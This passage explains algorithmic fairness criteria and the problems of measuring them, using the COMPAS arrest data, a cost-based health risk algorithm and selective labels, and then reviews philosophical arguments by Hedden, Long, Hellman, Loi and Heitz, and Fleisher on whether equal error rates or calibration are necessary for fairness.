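An auditor who knows how many people the records miss, but not which ones, can still calculate a range for each measure. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, find the ends of each range by assuming that the system selected either all of the missed people or none of them. If the records miss 100 people in group b, the true positive rate could be from 160/300 to 260/300, or 53% to 87%. The false positive rate could be between 9% and 23%, and the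 positive predictive value between 50% and 81%. An error affecting a tenth of the group therefore leaves the auditor unable to tell which group has the higher true positive rate.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts care about new crimes, but the COMPAS data record new arrests. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova considered what would follow if white defendants in Broward County reoffended as often as Black defendants, but the police had failed to arrest the additional white offenders, who would make up about 12% of white defendants.

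Counting the undetected offenders correctly would remove the gap in base rates but not the gaps in error rates. It would lower the false positive rate for white defendants if COMPAS had labelled more than 23% of these offenders higher-risk, and raise the false negative rate for white defendants if that share was below 52%. If the share was between 23% and 52%, both gaps would be larger than the published ones. Outside that range, one gap would shrink and the other would grow.

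Whether the police miss more white offenders depends on the crime. The paper cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a more reliable measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender.

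Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, mostly because police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests less often. The paper suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities that have been mistreated may cooperate less with the police.

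For these crimes, arrest records would miss more Black offenders than white ones, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. An auditor therefore cannot correct COMPAS by assuming that arrests always overstate crime by Black people. The police data are not conclusive either, because they omit unreported crimes.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known study of a badly chosen outcome is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs, who can then receive extra help from a care programme. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used tool at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following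 year, without using race.

The score was close to satisfying sufficiency as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care and mistrust of doctors contribute to this difference in cost.

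The same score therefore approximately satisfies sufficiency if Y is cost and violates it if Y is illness. An auditor with only the cost records would have found almost nothing wrong. Illnesses could be under-recorded for people who see doctors less, but Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score, so the finding does not depend on diagnoses alone.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used data on illnesses that would not have been available to any model in advance. For a more realistic test, they trained new models to predict different outcomes and compared the 3%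 of patients with the highest scores from each.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the outcome to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess of illnesses among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

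Finding a better outcome may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that could identify the less biased outcome from a sample of 1,024 patients. The method compares outcomes already recorded, so it would not help a hospital that kept only bills.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Even accurate records are often incomplete, because an employer learns Y only for the people it hires, and a bank only for the people it lends to. In the running example, the employer could calculate the positive predictive values of 80% and 50% but neither error rate, because it would never learn that it had rejected 100 qualified people from group a and 40 from group b.

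Testing new software on people hired in the past can therefore be misleading. Suppose the firm used to hire every qualified person from group a, but only the 50 of 200 qualified people from group b who had a degree. The new software selects 80% of qualified people in group a. In group b, it selects 80% of qualified people with a degree and 40% of those without. In the firm's records of past hires, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but among all 200 qualified people in group b it is 50%.

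People missing from the data can also distort selection rates. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that "women candidates know not to apply to". It might select equal shares of its male and female applicants only because its reputation has deterred most women from applying.

A firm can also influence the outcomes it records. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more people in that group may default, and a model trained on the results will correctly predict that they are riskier. The records are accurate, but the bank helped create the difference in base rates.

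Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found that each had at least one of these three problems (a poor stand-in for the outcome, missing people, or outcomes that the organization influences). About 60% had all three. They then calculated how far the true gaps could differ from the measured ones. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, 5% wrong outcomes and 5% missing people were enough that the true violation could be the largest possible in the worst case, where the errors fall wherever they distort the measurement most. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion, followed by equalized odds and then predictive parity.

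| Fault | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome is wrong | Measured correctly | Distorted | Distorted | A second measure for a sample of people, such as a laboratory test or a blind reassessment |
| Outcome known only for people selected | Measured correctly | Error rates unknown | Only positive predictive values known | Outcomes for a random sample of rejected people |
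| Organization influences the outcome | Measured correctly | Distorted | Distorted | Random variation in the policy, such as the interest rate |
| Some people never apply | Distorted | Distorted | Can be distorted | A comparison with everyone who could have applied |

Some of this evidence is hard to collect. If the employer hired 100 rejected applicants from group b at random to check its records, about 94 of them would be unqualified according to those records. A court has stronger reasons not to release defendants at random. But where cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some defendants whom a strict judge would have kept in jail.

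## Whether a violated criterion shows unfairness

Even if an auditor has accurate records, plenty of data and a good account of what caused a gap between groups, whether the gap makes the system unfair is still a moral question. The answer depends on how fairness criteria relate to fairness.

### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

A criterion is necessary for fairness if every fair system satisfies it, so a violation proves unfairness. It is sufficient for fairness if every system that satisfies it is fair. (This meaning of "sufficient" is different from the one in the sufficiency criterion, Y ⊥ A | R.) A criterion may instead only provide evidence, so that a violation makes unfairness more likely without proving it.

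Fleisher observes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that auditors tend to treat a criterion as necessary for fairness, while developers who train a model to satisfy one treat it as sufficient. Sufficiency is hard to defend because unfair systems can satisfy a criterion. The employer who hired from group b at random had equal selection rates, and the bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood had calibrated scores. Philosophers have therefore argued mostly about whether any criterion is necessary. A criterion isn't necessary if even one fair system violates it.

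### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes such a system. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random and then enters room A or room B at random. The coins are biased, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The argument has three premises:

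1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses only the label, which is clearly the right information and has nothing to do with the rooms.
3. The coin predictor can violate every statistical criterion under discussion except calibration within groups.

It follows that none of the other criteria is necessary. "Fair" here means not unfair to anyone because of the group they belong to.

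For the third premise, suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (heads predicted) | 60% | 50% |
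| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these gaps. The gaps arise because the coins in room A have chances further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. This is the problem of inframarginality again. Calibration within groups still holds because each coin's score is its actual chance in both rooms.

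Hedden extends the argument from coins to a hypothetical well-calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default, applied to people who are then randomly divided between two rooms. Social injustice may have affected some of these people's records, but the predictor can still violate the same criteria between the rooms without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

### Replies to the coin argument

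The third premise is arithmetic, but critics can question the second. One objection is that the predictions don't affect anyone, so they cannot be unfair. Hedden answers that this concedes the predictor is fair. We can also add payouts that depend on the score and the toss, and still nobody is treated differently because of their room.

A paper by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi makes a more specific objection, which Hertweck (2023) summarizes in *People are not coins*. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas real systems judge one person from data about other people. As Fleisher reports the argument, separation applies only to predictions based on data about others. Fleisher replies by changing the example. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and we label each coin according to how others from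 its batch have landed. We then use the predictions to distribute a scarce good that society has decided to allot by lottery. The predictor still seems fair, even though it now judges each coin from data about other coins.

This answers the objection as stated, but a related difference remains. The label contains everything anyone could know about the next toss, so nobody in room B can complain that the predictor should have learned more. But an employer that makes more mistakes about group b may have collected less information about that group, and defenders of equal error rates have that situation in mind.

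The most important objection is that the example leaves out why groups matter. Hedden concedes that the rooms are not socially constructed, have never been a basis for oppression, and do not affect anyone's coin, whereas race and gender influence both how people behave and what their records contain. The reply is that one counterexample, even an unrealistic one, refutes the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness.

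That is correct if the claim covers any two groups. But a defender can make the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary between groups with a history of unjust treatment. The examples of the coins and the people in random rooms don't refute this claim, because neither includes such groups.

Refuting it requires cases about real groups, and Fleisher collects several. In one, from the philosopher Clinton Castro, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of committing a violent offence. More men than women are at high risk, so men who would not have offended are more likely to be offered counselling than women who would not have. The false positive rates differ, but the arrangement seems fair. A defender could reply that the criterion applies only when a false positive is a burden. But each such restriction requires an auditor to use more moral judgement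 in deciding whether the criterion applies.

A defender of a criterion could instead say that violating it always counts somewhat against a system, even when other considerations outweigh the violation. Hedden replies that if the coin predictor is perfectly fair, its violations do not count against it even slightly. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what is even slightly unfair about basing predictions on the coins' labels.

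### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that false positive rates do not measure fairness. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
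| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are mistakes | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that the grading is unfair to his section because A papers there are four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to section 2, and gives an argument in three steps:

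1. A higher false positive rate in their own group gives people no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint that the procedure is unfair.
3. If nobody in a group has such a complaint, the inequality does not make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long's argument depends mostly on its first step, which is that Filbert faced a 20% risk of error and would have faced the same risk in section 1. But 20% is the risk for someone who knows only that they got a B. Filbert also knows that his paper deserves an A, and for such papers the error rates in the two sections are 10% and 40%.

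Whether he would have done better in section 1 depends on why those rates differ. If the teacher judges each paper only on its text, the A papers in section 2 must look weaker on average, and Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section. If the teacher grades section 2 more harshly because its papers are usually worse, Filbert has a reason to wish he had been in section 1, even if the Bs are equally reliable. The comparison is less secure for race, because belonging to another group might have changed the record used to calculate the score.

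The example also has a flaw. Its numbers imply that 90% of the As in section 1 are deserved, but only 60% of those in section 2. The grades satisfy predictive parity but not sufficiency, although Long regards calibration as necessary for fairness.

A separate argument is that equal false positive rates would require changes nobody has reason to make. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1. Or suppose a programme gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize its false positive rates, the programme would have to set a higher threshold for Black people, so some of them would get nothing while white people with the same risk were paid.

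Long also explains why the criterion seems attractive. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery gives every man and woman the same 20% chance of exclusion, which looks like equal false positive rates. But the organizers know who is short enough, while a court cannot run a fair lottery among people who would not reoffend because it does not know who they are.

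On this view, the fairness of a decision depends on the threshold, which should reflect how bad each mistake is. Let c be the harm of detaining someone who would not reoffend, and d the harm of releasing someone who would. If correct decisions do no harm, detaining a person with risk p is better when p × d > (1 − p) × c, which gives

threshold = c/(c + d).

If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold for detention is 75%. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, so that a wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold for those defendants should be 80%. Different thresholds can therefore be fair because the harms differ, but a difference in base rates doesn't justify them.

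Miscalibrated scores have the same effect as unjustified thresholds. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 detains Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. Long concludes that, once the thresholds are right, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

### Hellman's case for looking at the ratio of errors

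Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also starts from the consequences of mistakes but reaches a different conclusion about what to measure. Equal predictive values concern how far a judge should believe a score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. What someone should do does not always follow from what they should believe. After a bat is found in the house, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who is probably not infected, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

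Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates between groups. Her example is a medical test for two groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 76% |
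| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| Ratio of the two error rates | 6.5 | 0.14 |

A positive result is about equally reliable for both groups, but the test's errors are mostly false positives for Greens and false negatives for Blues. In ProPublica's published data, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

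Hellman regards unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in themselves. Nor do unequal ratios show that the tool gives false positives less weight in one group. The coin predictor's ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although it uses the same threshold and so weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way in both rooms.

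Long and Hellman reach different conclusions, but both deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves and accept that such rates can be a sign of unfairness. They disagree about calibration. Long thinks a fair procedure requires it, while Hellman thinks it mainly concerns belief.

Hellman supports this with the example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether its mistakes tend to give them better or worse grades than they deserve, so unequal accuracy alone does not reveal who is harmed. But Long's example of the judge shows that belief and action are hard to separate, because someone who unknowingly relies on miscalibrated scores will treat people with the same risk differently.

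The disagreement also affects what an auditor should do. Long would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibration and wrong thresholds, and expects a focus on false positive rates to be "a distraction, not a guide". Hellman would treat an unequal ratio as a warning and then try to make the tool more accurate, if necessary by using race to determine which other features count. For instance, housing instability might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people. Greater accuracy is worth having, but the earlier examples showed that it does not always bring error rates closer together.

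### Whether calibration is a requirement

The coin example cannot show that calibration is necessary, because it is designed so that calibration cannot be violated. Hedden argues for calibration much as Kleinberg and colleagues argued for sufficiency, on the grounds that using a score that means different things in two groups seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

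Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether violating calibration is unfair depends on how people use the scores. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, this means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when the treatment makes the group worse off or comes from hostility or a belief that its members are inferior.

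In their first case, miscalibration is unfair. Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. A film they enjoy is worth +1, one they don't enjoy −1, and not watching 0, so they watch whenever the score is above 0.5. Ann's scores are accurate, and if the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he also watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service makes this mistake for men in general, it discriminates against them.

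Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose the system wrongly recommends films to men and women at the same rate, but those films have a 10% chance of pleasing the men and a 40% chance of pleasing the women. The average loss from each such recommendation is 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides who gets parole, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge has calibrated scores but uses different thresholds for men and women to equalize the error rates. Because the base rates differ, the resulting "high risk" and "low risk" labels cannot satisfy sufficiency. Loi and Heitz argue that the judge still does not discriminate against either group, because men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same harm on average.

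This second case is less decisive than the first. The underlying scores are calibrated, and only the labels violate the criterion. Loi and Heitz defend using the labels because the labels are what affect the prisoners. But Long could accept that labels need not satisfy sufficiency and still object to the thresholds, which can lead to different decisions for a man and a woman with the same risk. The case works only if fairness depends on average harm to groups rather than on equal treatment of people with equal risk.

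Whether the harm is equal also depends on which people it is averaged over. Suppose 50% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of such people in prison. The average harm among people who would not reoffend is then the same for men and women, but the average over all prisoners is 0.10 for men and 0.16 for women. Loi and Heitz show that equalizing the average over all prisoners does not require calibration either.

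Other examples also suggest that a lack of calibration need not be unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think it entails unfair bias. Fleisher imagines a city that removes lead paint from houses. Missing a house could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the scoring system gives every house the highest score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score goes with a higher chance of lead paint for them, but nobody has been treated unfairly. A defender of calibration can reply that this "score" is a decision to treat every house. Calibration would then be required only of numbers that people use as estimates of risk, and the film example supports requiring it for those numbers.

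### The moral views behind the criteria

These disagreements are easier to follow if we ask what someone would have to believe about fairness for each criterion to matter.

| Moral view | What fairness requires | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each group receives the same share of the good | Independence |
| Equal treatment of the equally deserving | People who deserve the same have the same chance, whatever their group | Separation, if Y measures what people deserve |
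| Decisions based on accurate evidence | The same score justifies the same belief about anyone | Sufficiency, or calibration within groups |

Equal shares is most plausible for goods to which everyone has the same claim, such as places on a public training course. It can also be justified by a concern with inequality itself. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. This is a strong objection to treating a lender's most profitable threshold as neutral. But concern for welfare does not always support equal selection rates, because a loan may leave someone who cannot repay it worse off.

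Michele Loi, Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari have worked out the view about desert most fully. As Fleisher explains it, they hold that a procedure is unfair if it predictably favors one group over another among equally deserving people. "Deserving" covers whatever justifies different treatment, including need. If a school gives money to pupils who would otherwise drop out, the relevant basis is need, so equally needy pupils in each group should have the same chance of help, as separation requires. In other cases, the same principle leads to sufficiency. The principle is harder to apply to prisoners, because it is unclear whether they already deserve different treatment for future crimes they have not committed.

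Fleisher objects that even within one context, such a principle does not make a criterion necessary for fairness. The school might give more help to Black pupils to redress past wrongs. The programme would then violate separation but could still be fair. This objection works only if affirmative action is fair, which is contested, and Loi and colleagues could reply that past injustice changes who deserves help.

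Patty and Penn (2023) formalize the link between error rates and individual complaints in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, and predictive parity is equivalent to a condition they call prejudice-freeness. In economics, envy-freeness usually means that nobody would prefer another person's position to their own. Long applies a similar test to Filbert and gets the opposite result, which suggests that the result depends heavily on what people are assumed to know about themselves when they compare positions.

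### What the impossibility theorems show

If several incompatible criteria are all necessary for fairness, the theorems imply that a fair system is usually impossible when base rates differ. Many researchers have read the theorems this way, but Hedden and Long conclude instead that some of the criteria are not necessary for fairness.

There is a dilemma only for someone who accepts at least two of the three moral views for the same decision. A person who cares only about accurate evidence has no reason to regret unequal error rates in themselves, and a person who cares only about equal shares has no reason to regret unequal predictive values. But it is reasonable to accept more than one view in a case like pretrial detention. A defendant who would not reoffend can object to being more likely to be jailed than similar people in another group, and any defendant can object to being jailed while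 someone more likely to reoffend goes home.

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) accept that the criteria conflict and argue for keeping all of them. They say that dropping one would silence the people whose idea of fairness it expresses and lose information about a concept too varied for a single definition. They also argue that training on conflicting goals can stop a model from exploiting the quirks of one measure. These are good reasons to report several criteria, but a court still has to choose thresholds, and it cannot determine from the measures alone which gap to accept.

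Fleisher avoids the dilemma by treating every criterion as evidence, since pieces of evidence can conflict without any contradiction. How much a violation reveals depends on how likely it would be if the system were fair. In terms of odds,

odds of unfairness after the finding = odds before × P(violation | unfair) ÷ P(violation | fair).

If a fair credit score must be calibrated and the groups' base rates differ, it will almost certainly have unequal false positive rates. P(violation | fair) is then close to 1, so finding a violation barely changes the odds that the score is unfair. The size of the gap can still be informative, because base rates account for only part of a gap like the one in the COMPAS data.

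Fleisher nevertheless counts the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS as strong evidence of unfairness, because they reflect a difference in rearrest rates that itself results from injustice. Hedden could agree about the injustice but would locate it in society rather than in the predictor. They therefore disagree partly about whether an auditor is judging the tool alone or the whole system of policing and courts that uses it. Fleisher adds that in a just society a fair score would satisfy both calibration and equal false positive rates, although the coin example shows that this would require similar distributions of risk as well as equal base rates.

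Treating a criterion as evidence also changes what counts as a remedy. A court could equalize false positive rates by giving white defendants higher scores, but Black defendants would be just as likely to go to jail as before. Fleisher compares such changes to managing the news, because they remove the sign of a problem but not the problem itself. Hedden makes a related point with congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poorer drivers most. A city could exempt those drivers, but it would often do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a government might leave an accurate predictor alone and change the thresholds, the penalties or the conditions that produced the different base rates. Hedden accepts that when such changes are politically impossible, there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a predictor that is fair in itself.
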